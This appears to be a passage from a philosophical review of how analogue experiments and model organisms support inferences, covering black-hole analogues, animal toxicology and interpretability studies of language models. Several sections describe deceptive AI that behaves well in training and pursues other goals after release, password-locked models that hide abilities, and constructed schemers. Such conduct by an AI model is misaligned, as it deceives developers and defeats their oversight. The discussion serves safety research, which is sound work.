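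The dilemma may hold for black holes, but it doesn't hold for every inference from one system to another. Someone who saw a single toss decide which coin went into each of Bartha's boxes could confirm that the boxes were linked without having seen how the toss landed. Tossing the coin from the remaining box would then give evidence about the coin in the other. Language model researchers can look for similar independent evidence of a link. If they train models of many sizes by one recipe and find that a range of behaviours at one size reliably predicts the same behaviours at the next, they have evidence of how closely behaviour at different sizes is related before anyone tests a particular behaviour in the largest model.

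### Stars, pendulums and what counts as the same kind of system

Evans and Thébault accept that the argument for analogue confirmation is also circular in another way. It relies on the rule that what happens in one type of system also happens in another, inaccessible type, but the reliability of that rule is in question. They call this "rule circularity" and think it is harmless if scientists can support the rule by independent reasoning, a strategy they call "inductive triangulation".

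Experimenters can address doubts about inferences from one type of system to another by finding an effect in one type, predicting it in a second and checking the prediction. To address doubts about inferences to inaccessible systems, Evans and Thébault use the example of stars. Nobody can observe light directly from the core of a star, but astrophysicists built a well-supported theory of the nuclear reactions there by combining laboratory measurements of reaction rates with the brightness of stars and the abundance of elements. Later they detected neutrinos, particles that escape straight from the core of the Sun. The first measurements disagreed with the theory, and the two matched only after physicists learned that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth.

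The example shows that scientists can confirm hypotheses about inaccessible systems. It gives less support for relying on source experiments alone, since the starlight and the neutrinos came from the stars themselves. Evans and Thébault agree that fluid experiments could not establish Hawking radiation on their own.

They also argue that if scientists may reason from one type of system to another, and from accessible systems to inaccessible ones, then they may do both at once. This seems too quick. Suppose findings carry over well between models with one billion and ten billion parameters, and from this year's small models to next year's. Both patterns could still break down for a huge future model, because the size that prevents anyone from testing it yet could also make it behave differently.

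What makes two systems the same kind is disputed. Crowther and colleagues think it depends on the behaviour under study and on which equations describe it, so the systems need not be made of the same material. On this view, a pendulum and an electrical circuit are the same kind of system for an experiment on resonance, and so are air, water and smoke for an experiment on vortices. This is why they define analogue experiments by the inaccessibility of the target.

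Karen Crowther has since given up that definition. In a later paper, she objects that it rules out confirmation from the start and conflicts with the common belief that ordinary experiments can provide knowledge of inaccessible systems. She now argues that there is nothing special about analogue experiments, which are either conventional experiments or material analogies (inferences from physical likeness). She still thinks that the inaccessibility of black holes creates particular difficulties for confirming Hawking radiation.

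If she is right, we cannot infer anything about the value of Haseeb and Tahir's experiment from the label "analogue experiment". Someone who wants to apply it to a frontier model has to show that the two models are the same kind of system with respect to this misbehaviour, or that they are alike in ways that matter to it. Both are called language models, but that is not enough to show either.

### Likeness as evidence

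The idea of a material analogy comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who contrasted it in the 1960s with a formal analogy, in which two systems share a mathematical structure and perhaps nothing else, like the spring and the circuit that obey the same equation. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, revive Hesse's account as a middle way between Dardashti's side and Crowther's. A material analogy has to meet three conditions:

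- Scientists can recognise the similarities before they make the inference and without relying on it.
- The similarities are relevant to what causes or explains the behaviour.
- Scientists know of no critical difference that would undermine the inference.

Nappo and Cangiotti think that dumb holes meet all three. Black holes and dumb holes both have a stable horizon and waves with a maximum speed, and in both cases unknown or different physics takes over at very short wavelengths. Physicists accept these similarities whether or not they trust Hawking's calculation, so using them does not beg the question. If a dumb hole radiates even though the smooth equations fail at tiny scales, physicists can be slightly more confident that the same kind of failure does not stop a black hole from radiating.

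They also argue that the circularity objection would rule out too much. Galileo saw moving patterns of light and shadow on the Moon and inferred that it had mountains, because mountains on Earth cast similar shadows. His inference assumed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had confirmed, but it would be odd to deny that he had evidence of mountains.

The condition about critical differences is the easiest to contest. Curiel (2021), in *Dumb Hole Disanalogies*, lists ways that dumb holes differ from black holes. The most serious, in his view, is that the sound in a dumb hole is a disturbance of the medium that forms the horizon, whereas Hawking radiation is not a disturbance of spacetime. Nappo and Cangiotti answer that Hawking-like radiation survives many changes to the assumed physics at short wavelengths. But they admit that the results become ambiguous when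 the fluid's behaviour at short wavelengths departs only slightly from the simple theory, and that nobody fully understands why.

Nappo and Cangiotti offer a Bayesian model that is closer to the one they criticise than they suggest. It replaces $X$ with the statement $B$, that the radiation does not depend on physical details across a range that includes both black holes and fluids. They also assume that if $B$ is false, radiation from the fluid does not make radiation from black holes any less likely. That assumption fails if $B$ combines two independent facts, one about each system, because if $B$ is false, a success in the fluid makes it more likely that the fact about black holes is the false one. So they also need a link between the two systems, but they base it on particular similarities instead of a theorem. A critic can therefore go through the list of similarities and point out which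 are irrelevant or which differences it leaves out.

The two accounts lead to different advice. Dardashti and colleagues recommend experiments in media that physicists understand less well, and they value variety. Nappo and Cangiotti would rather experiment on a well-understood system and make it as similar as possible to the target. They expect another kind of source system to add little unless it removes a difference that might have mattered. For language models, Nappo and Cangiotti's advice looks better. After three successes with small models, testing a larger model trained by something like a frontier recipe would reduce the gap in size to the target, while testing a fourth small model from another company would not.

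### Plausible or confirmed

Bartha thinks part of the disagreement comes from treating all analogies alike, and in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* he distinguishes them by how much support they give. A strong analogy makes a hypothesis probable. An intermediate one raises the hypothesis's probability. A weak one shows only that the hypothesis is plausible, meaning it deserves a prior probability too large to ignore.

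His example of a strong analogy is the work of William Froude, a nineteenth-century engineer who tested model ships in water. Froude found that a model and a full-sized ship are comparable when they have the same value of

$$F = \frac{v}{\sqrt{lg}},$$

where $v$ is the ship's speed, $l$ the length of its hull and $g$ the strength of gravity. The resistance from waves and eddies then grows with the cube of the length. To learn about a 100-metre ship at 10 metres per second, an engineer can tow a four-metre model at 2 metres per second, because a hull 25 times longer has the same $F$ at five times the speed. The engineer then multiplies the measured resistance by $25^3$, or 15,625. Engineers had used model ships before Froude, but their predictions were unreliable because they did not know what to hold fixed.

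A weak analogy has no such rule and at best suggests one. Around 1870 physicists wondered whether hydrogen emits light at particular frequencies for the same reason that a string sounds particular notes. If so, the frequencies should have been simple multiples of one fundamental frequency. In 1871 George Stoney found some that fitted the ratio 20:27:32, but those numbers are not simple, and many of the expected frequencies were missing. The analogy had given physicists a reason to check the idea, but the results counted against it.

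Bartha argues that analogies used to explain tend to be weaker than analogies used to predict, because other explanations may fit equally well. The archaeologist Christopher Donnan noticed that modern potters in the Peruvian Andes who share a kiln mark their pots so that each can identify their own. Ancient Moche pots from the same region have similar marks, and Donnan concluded only that shared kilns were a possible explanation. Researchers who find a mechanism in a small network and a similar behaviour in a large one are in much the same position, because the large network may produce the behaviour in another way.

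Haseeb and Tahir's result is very different from a test on a model ship, because nobody knows of a quantity like $F$ that researchers could match between a small model and a frontier model to make their rates of misbehaviour comparable. The result does at least make it plausible that bad medical advice could spoil a frontier model's answers about politics. Whether that counts as confirmation depends partly on whether someone had already given the idea a probability. It does for someone who raises that probability from 1% to 10%, but someone who had never thought of the idea has no earlier probability to compare. Bartha himself thinks that the distinction between plausibility and confirmation is not always critical, because plausibility arguments also contribute to a hypothesis's overall probability.

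### Understanding without confirmation

One response to these objections is to value analogue experiments for the understanding they give rather than for confirmation. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* develops this view for experiments in which a controllable quantum system, the source, stands in for another, the target. Scientists observe a phenomenon in the source and use a material analogy to make what the book calls a speculative inference that it also happens in the target. This can give them how-possibly understanding, a grasp of how the target might work. Schelling's checkerboard gives the same kind of understanding of segregated housing. But the book treats some quantum simulations as much closer to conventional experiments.

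Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann argue that a toy model (a very simple, idealised scientific model) can give more than this when it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A sun with a single planet is a toy model within Newton's theory of gravity, and astronomers can use that theory to calculate how much difference the missing planets make. They may then understand how the real planet moves. Schelling's checkerboard has no such theory, so nobody can calculate what its simplifications leave out. Toy networks are currently more like the checkerboard, but they would be more like the one-planet model if there were a confirmed theory of how training works in networks of every size.

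The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists use a machine learning model to study something in the world, the main obstacle to understanding is often link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model being a black box. Doctors already know a lot about how the look of a mole relates to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its computations. There is no comparable background knowledge to support a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

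Sullivan was writing about networks as tools for studying other things, but the idea also applies to networks that stand in for other networks. Researchers can know exactly what every part of a toy network does and still have great link uncertainty about a frontier model. Knowing the toy network's internals does not reduce this uncertainty, which is about how the toy network relates to the frontier model.

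Claiming that analogue experiments give only understanding does not fully avoid the objections to confirmation. To understand how a frontier model *actually* comes to misbehave, a researcher needs an explanation that is true of that model, and evidence that it is true would have to support the same inference from the small system to the frontier model that confirmation requires. Without that evidence, the researcher has only how-possibly understanding, which is an account of how the misbehaviour could arise. This can still be very valuable, particularly when people had no idea how something could happen at all, but a researcher who writes that a toy network "sheds light on" frontier models should make clear which kind of understanding they mean.

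### What an experiment can do without a link

Even Crowther and colleagues find plenty of uses for dumb holes. An experiment on one can serve as a proof of concept, help physicists find consequences of their equations that they had missed, or show that an effect is robust across several kinds of fluid. It also teaches physicists about fluids, which are interesting in themselves. Small language models are interesting in themselves too, since many people use them.

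A single case can also refute a universal claim. Suppose a developer argues, "Narrow training only ever has narrow effects, so our frontier model is safe to fine-tune on this data." The bad medical adviser shows that the general claim is false. Although this result is strictly about the small model, it should also change the developer's mind about the large one. Say the developer was 80% sure of the general claim and thought that, if it were false, the frontier model would have a 30% chance of misbehaving. The developer would then have put the model's overall chance of misbehaving at 6%. Refuting the general claim raises that estimate to 30%, unless the developer has some reason to think that only small models are exceptions.

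So the experiment has confirmed something about the target, at least for this developer. They can't object that the reasoning is circular, because they supplied the link themselves when they applied one rule to models of every size. Someone who had judged each size separately could consistently stay at 6%.

Finally, a small experiment can suggest a test. A developer could reuse Haseeb and Tahir's training data, prompts and grading method with a much larger model, and the result would be direct evidence about that model whether or not the small one resembles it. But developers cannot run every test they think of, and one who chooses this test because a small model failed it is already treating that failure as some reason to expect trouble in the large model.

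## How biologists justify inference from model organisms to other species

Toxicologists face a similar problem when a chemical gives rats cancer. They can't test it on people, so they have to judge how likely it is to cause cancer in humans too. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews with language models in mind.

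### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two species, because they have fewer reasons for doubt. The policy also gives no guidance once someone finds a difference.

Inference from model organisms can support opposite conclusions about humans, depending on which species is tested. Aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and other crops, causes liver cancer in rats. But Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025) report in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* that a standard strain of laboratory mice developed no tumours at doses as high as 150,000 parts per billion. Someone who had tested only mice would conclude that aflatoxin is safe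 for humans, whereas the rat results suggest that it is dangerous.

The obvious way to justify an extrapolation is to show that the relevant mechanism is the same in the source and the target. Steel's "extrapolator's circle" is the problem that if researchers already knew the human mechanism well enough to compare it with the rat's, they wouldn't need the rats. Crowther and colleagues make much the same complaint about black holes. Trott points out that calling the rat result a hypothesis for others to test in humans doesn't help, because researchers typically use rats when they can't run that test. *Models and mechanisms* adds that any account of extrapolation must work when source and target differ in causally relevant ways, as animals and humans often do.

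### Comparing only the steps that matter

Steel's way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the process in the source step by step, ask where the target is most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome, and compare the two there. For aflatoxin the process is roughly this:

1. Liver enzymes turn the toxin into a highly reactive compound, an epoxide.
2. Other enzymes neutralise some of the epoxide, mainly by attaching it to a molecule called glutathione.
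3. Some of the remaining epoxide binds to DNA and forms what chemists call adducts.
4. The adducts cause mutations, and some of these lead to tumours.

Toxicologists can follow all four steps in a living rat. They can't do that in people, but they can study the early steps in human liver cells in a dish.

Which step they compare matters a great deal. Mice look the most vulnerable at the first step, where Eaton and colleagues report that mouse liver produces the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver. But according to the evidence Steel cites, the crucial difference is at the second step, where mice neutralise the epoxide extremely well and rats and humans do not. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation* supports this explanation, reporting that mice become sensitive to the toxin's effects on the liver when researchers disable the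 gene for one neutralising enzyme. Steel concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

A partial check can be enough when the process has a bottleneck, a step through which all the earlier ones exert their influence. Suppose that the first two steps affect cancer only through the number of adducts they leave behind. Researchers who measure adducts in human cells then need to know only that adducts lead to tumours in much the same way in both species, not what every human enzyme does. This breaks the circle, because the check requires some knowledge of humans but not whether aflatoxin gives them cancer. Toxicologists also had some direct evidence that people exposed to aflatoxin were more likely to get liver cancer. That correlation could have had another cause, but the rat experiments and cell comparisons made this less likely.

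Later measurements complicate the case. In *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (2023), Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues gave aflatoxin to liver cells from mice, rats and three human donors and followed the products for 24 hours. The human cells were poor at the glutathione step, as expected, but the rat cells handled it much as the mouse cells did. The rat cells still ended up with the most DNA adducts, according to *Aflatoxin B1*, a 2026 review. The rat therefore remains a better guide than the mouse to whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, but it is a less certain guide to how strongly. Earlier measurements had found fewer adducts in rats than in humans, and Trott takes this to suggest that the effect in humans is at least as large as in rats. The newer results suggest the opposite, although Eaton and colleagues warn that enzyme levels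 in liver cells can change once the cells are in a dish.

### When a partial check misleads

In 2006 six volunteers took TGN1412, a drug that activates immune cells through a receptor on their surface. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes how researchers prepared for this trial. The outer part of the receptor has the same sequence in monkeys and humans. The volunteers received one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused monkeys no observable harm, yet they suffered a catastrophic immune reaction. This probably happened because the human cells that drove the reaction carry the receptor and their monkey counterparts do not. The researchers had been right about the mechanism that humans share with monkeys, but humans also had another one.

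Comparative process tracing can miss this sort of difference because researchers trace the process they know about. The same could happen with the bad medical adviser. Even if a frontier model shared the small model's tendency to generalise from bad advice, it might also recognise the advice as bad and treat it as an exception, or have another ability that made the harm worse.

Biologists can't certify a model organism as suitable in general. Rats were useful for predicting the effects of aflatoxin in humans, but misleading for statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. The first statin had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it largely gave up on it. Akira Endo, who had discovered the drug, then found that rat livers compensate by making more of the enzyme it blocks. The drug did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now a standard treatment.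 *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recommends testing species that differ from one another as well as from humans, because a result that appears in all of them is unlikely to be due to a trait peculiar to one. When one species responds differently, as the rat did, researchers can find out why and use the explanation to decide what to look for in humans.

Steel discusses another complication, from social science. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first most people gained. But two crops had to be harvested quickly, so landowners began renting machines, and poor villagers lost wages. Even an accurate account of the old village economy would have failed to predict this, because the project changed the economy. Training also changes the neural network that researchers are trying to trace, so a mechanism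 they find before fine-tuning may work differently afterwards.

### What a model organism represents

Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, distinguish two ways biologists generalise from a species. The species' representational scope is the range of other organisms to which they apply the results, and its representational target is the set of phenomena they use it to study. For example, researchers identified genes in the nematode worm *C. elegans* that control programmed cell death, the orderly process by which an organism disposes of its own cells, and later found corresponding genes in humans.

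Shared ancestry gives biologists a reason to expect such matches. If many related species have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it too, and its other descendants are likely to have some version of it. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to leave a viable animal, and this limits how much the versions can differ. The argument works better for the parts of a mechanism than for its overall effect on an animal, as the drug trial showed. Ankeny and Leonelli also insist that each inference from one species to another needs its own empirical support.

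Likeness to the target is only one reason biologists choose a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) lists twenty criteria they use, including ease of supply, cost, previous use and institutional support. It also describes the physiologist August Krogh's 1929 principle that for many problems there is some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. Researchers chose the squid to study nerve signals because it has an enormous nerve fibre, which made the measurements much easier.

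Biologists can reasonably choose an animal because it is convenient, but its convenience is not evidence that the results apply to other species. Kaplan (2025) argues in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* that cost, convenience and historical convention usually decide the choice, and that many studies are therefore a weak basis for extrapolation. He recommends paying more attention to comparisons between species and to how they evolved. The same criticism applies to AI researchers who choose a small open-weight model because it is free and easy to train, unless they also check how it resembles the models they want to understand.

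### How the term reached AI safety

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic borrowed the term "model organism" from biology in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They were especially worried about AI systems that deceive their developers, for instance by behaving well in training and pursuing a different goal after release. Researchers had little strong empirical evidence about such systems, so Hubinger and colleagues proposed building examples on purpose.

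The term "model organism" is a little misleading when applied to AI. Biologists found the fruit fly in nature and then standardised it, whereas AI researchers deliberately produce the fault they want to study. A closer parallel is an animal model of a human disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biomedical researchers may use an animal because its symptoms resemble the human ones, even when they don't know the cause of the disease or can't reproduce it. Similarly, a language model that researchers have trained to deceive may behave like one that became deceptive unintentionally, but for different reasons.

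The 2023 proposal ranks demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. More realistic ones show the misbehaviour in a setting that makes it likely, then under ordinary training, and finally under training designed to prevent it. Researchers start by giving the model a lot of help to misbehave, known in the proposal as "spoonfeeding", and gradually withdraw it. The amount of help the model still needs gives some idea of how far away the problem is.

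One commenter on the proposal thought that experiments with any spoonfeeding reveal little about what a model would do without it. Another replied that if training normally produces honest behaviour, the size of the incentive needed to make dishonest behaviour equally likely measures how strongly training favours honesty. This seems right for the model tested, but a larger model might need a much smaller incentive.

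Hubinger and colleagues themselves raised a related worry, that misalignment researchers induce may work differently from misalignment that arises on its own. They suggested inducing it in many ways and looking for explanations that hold across all of them. This is like testing several species, and it works only if the methods don't share a flaw.

AI researchers now build model organisms for at least three purposes, and each calls for a different connection to the target:

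- **Worst-case** model organisms test safety methods. A password-locked model, for example, hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and researchers see whether they can bring the ability out without it. Such a model need not resemble the target closely, but it must be at least as hard to deal with.
- **Natural** model organisms come from training that a developer might plausibly carry out, or from a small change to it. Models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, such as the bad medical adviser, belong here. The training has to resemble real training in the ways that produce the fault.
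- **Constructed** model organisms have a property that researchers trained into them directly, such as a tendency to scheme, by methods that no developer would use for a product. To learn about real schemers from them, researchers need the property to have similar effects however it arose. They can be more confident of this if several independent methods give the same result.

The requirement for worst-case models needs its own argument, even though it sounds the easiest to meet. An ability that researchers hide behind a password could be easier to expose than one that a model hides for its own reasons.

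### Likeness without descent

Most language models are transformers, learn from overlapping collections of text, and are trained in similar ways. These shared features are good reasons to expect some similarity, but they don't limit variation as descent does. Two models trained from scratch start with random weights, so neither inherits a mechanism from a common ancestor, and they may produce the same behaviour in different ways. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are an exception because they inherit its weights. Haseeb and Tahir's good and bad medical advisers share a base model with each other, but not with another company's frontier model.

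Biologists have to check that a model organism resembles its target even when the two species are closely related. Rats and mice, for example, respond to aflatoxin very differently. AI developers cannot appeal to shared ancestry, but they can do some checks that biologists cannot. They can inspect and alter the large model, and they can train a series of models of intermediate size, whereas nobody can breed a series of animals between a rat and a human.

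Some sceptics still expect current AI model organisms to contribute almost nothing to making advanced AI safe. They think these models are so poor that findings will predictably fail to carry over even to moderately stronger systems. They also complain that the research concentrates on strategic deception, only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But the extrapolator's circle is a problem for the sceptics too, because predicting that a finding will fail in a stronger system also takes some knowledge of that system. Milder sceptics agree about today's model organisms but think experiments on more capable, goal-directed systems might reveal general rules about how training shapes an AI's values. Those rules could carry over even if the individual findings did not.

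Hubinger defends the approach in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Researchers can tell whether a model organism is misaligned because they built its fault to be detectable. He hopes to generalise from these cases to models whose alignment nobody can reliably evaluate. That explains why the inference would be useful, but it also restates the extrapolator's circle. Hubinger expects more capable models to be better at hiding misalignment, so source and target may differ at the step that matters.

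He does suggest a way to check part of the target. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test but no better at keeping thoughts of deception out of its internal computation. Developers could look for the same internal step in a model organism and in a frontier model, much as toxicologists looked for DNA adducts in human cells. They would still have to rule out other routes by which the frontier model could deceive them.

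## Mechanisms found in toy networks and looked for in language models

Researchers have already searched larger models for mechanisms they first found in small ones, though these mechanisms were much simpler than deception. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept the network might be using and look for parts that match it.

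Toy networks are ideal for reverse engineering, but studying them alone cannot show whether a large network solves the same problem differently. A researcher who takes a mechanism from a toy network to a language model is mostly looking for a match, and a language model has so many parts that some may match without producing its answers. The most informative studies therefore change the suspected parts and check whether the model's answers change.

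### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

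The trained network uses trigonometry. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers using the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for sines. For each possible answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. Some wrong answers come close to 1 as well, so the network adds up the results for five values of $k$, and only the correct answer does well on all five. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved it.

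Even toy networks do not all use this method. In 2023, another team found that some one-layer transformers do the same task with a different one, which it called the Pizza, so the first method became known as the Clock algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings was enough to produce different circuits.

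Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three open models with six to eight billion parameters. The models did ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99 and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, respectively. Inside GPT-J, part of the representation of a number grows steadily with the number, while other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. The periods suit decimal numbers, since the part that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit.

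The paper tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on two sums with different first numbers. In the second run, the internal representation of the first number was replaced with a helix-shaped approximation of the one from the first run. This raised the model's score for the first sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete representation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not work. The paper also finds a helix for the sum itself in all three models, and traces which layers of GPT-J build it and which turn it into an answer.

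They suspect that those layers use the trigonometric identity to combine two helices into one, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answers of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Other researchers had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, and both accounts could be partly right. Models that read numbers one digit at a time must also need a further procedure.

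The toy network's particular frequencies did not reappear in these language models, but the models also represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and GPT-J depends on that representation to add. That mechanism is confirmed, while the trigonometric step remains a good guess.

### Copying from earlier in the text

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt, for instance to pick up a task from a few examples, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a simple copying mechanism might account for most of it in models of every size. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and the model later reaches "Ada". An attention head in an early layer has tagged each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" is tagged "Ada". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds the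 word tagged "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

The researchers studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th (a token is a word or part of a word). In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't link two heads in this way, barely improved until the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

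They had no such removal experiments for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. But models of all sizes with more than one layer showed the same abrupt improvement, by roughly the same amount, and they asked why their measurements would look the same if larger models used a different mechanism. They graded this argument "Analogy" in their table of evidence. They said that if it fails, the most likely reason is that larger models have room for other kinds of head that form at the same time.

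Three years later, Yin and Steinhardt did the removal experiments in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Adding that output to a model's computation can make the model do the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that some heads that carry this information in GPT-J are not induction heads.

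Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on 19 tasks, giving them ten worked examples before each new question. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap widened as models grew. Some heads score fairly high on measures of both types, so the researchers also removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so someone who studied only that model would have missed the difference.

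The original claim held up better on its own measure, the gap in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank with size. Much of the disagreement is therefore about construct validity, because predicting late tokens better is a different ability from learning a task from examples. The argument from continuity was weak for the same reason. Its measurements looked alike at every model size, but they did not track the ability for which the important heads changed.

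Larger models do have induction heads, but the small models were a poor guide to how much these heads matter for learning tasks from examples. The small models may have been a better guide to an early stage of training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

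### Gradient descent inside the prompt

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed a more ambitious account of in-context learning. They suggested that a transformer reading examples does something equivalent to gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, as if it were training a small model inside itself.

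Their toy task was linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden linear rule, and a new input $x_*$ whose output the network must predict. A learner that starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error would predict

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_*).$$

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this. It compares the new input with each earlier one, multiplies the strength of each match by a value attached to the earlier input, and adds up the results. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and $\eta/N$ is 0.2, both methods give $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is the correct answer under the rule "double it".

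The researchers then trained such a layer on random regression problems. Its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from rescalings that don't change the output. For this toy network, the evidence is about as good as evidence for a mechanism gets. The researchers expected the mechanism to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" in transformers generally.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse: that some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent on its prompt, and that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. The toy networks had trained only on regression problems in the same format as the test. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMa-7B, the hand-built solution would also need more than 99.99% of the entries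 in some weight matrices to be zero, but LLaMa-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse.

The researchers also compared how the model behaves when it learns from examples in its prompt and when it is trained on them. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMa-7B's answers depend on the order of the examples in its prompt, even more than the results of order-sensitive training methods do. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on eight examples of a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in its prompt.

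These results are strong evidence against the idea that putting examples in a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model on them. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent in some small part of the model, because Shen and colleagues could try only a few candidate parts. A process sensitive to the order of the examples could also include a step that resembles gradient descent.

Researchers continue to find constructions of this kind. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proves that attention with particular weights can imitate a method of training from scores, and that the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Such proofs establish what the architecture can do, but they offer only a possible explanation of how pretrained models work until someone shows that the models work that way.

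### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to the trait. In their main experiment, a teacher told to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any reference to owls. A student fine-tuned on those numbers still came to prefer owls.

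They also proved a theorem about it. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, it shows that under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student in the teacher's direction if both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and

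$$(\eta J^{\top}J\delta)\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher and normally moves towards it, whatever the training data is about. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two $J$s, and the result can be negative.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. The network has ten outputs for the digits and extra "ghost" outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, which changes the layers that all the outputs share. The student then learns to copy only the teacher's ghost outputs, without seeing the original images or their labels, and still classifies digits much better than chance.

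Language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because they take many training steps instead of one small one, and the student trains only on the numbers that the teacher happened to write. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it and found that a trait passes mainly through a steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Removing the pattern from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and removing the corresponding pattern from the student eliminated more than half.

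Blank and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent did not transmit traits, which seems at odds with a theorem about gradient descent. But Tang and colleagues got it to transmit traits in a language model with 160 million parameters by using a much higher learning rate.

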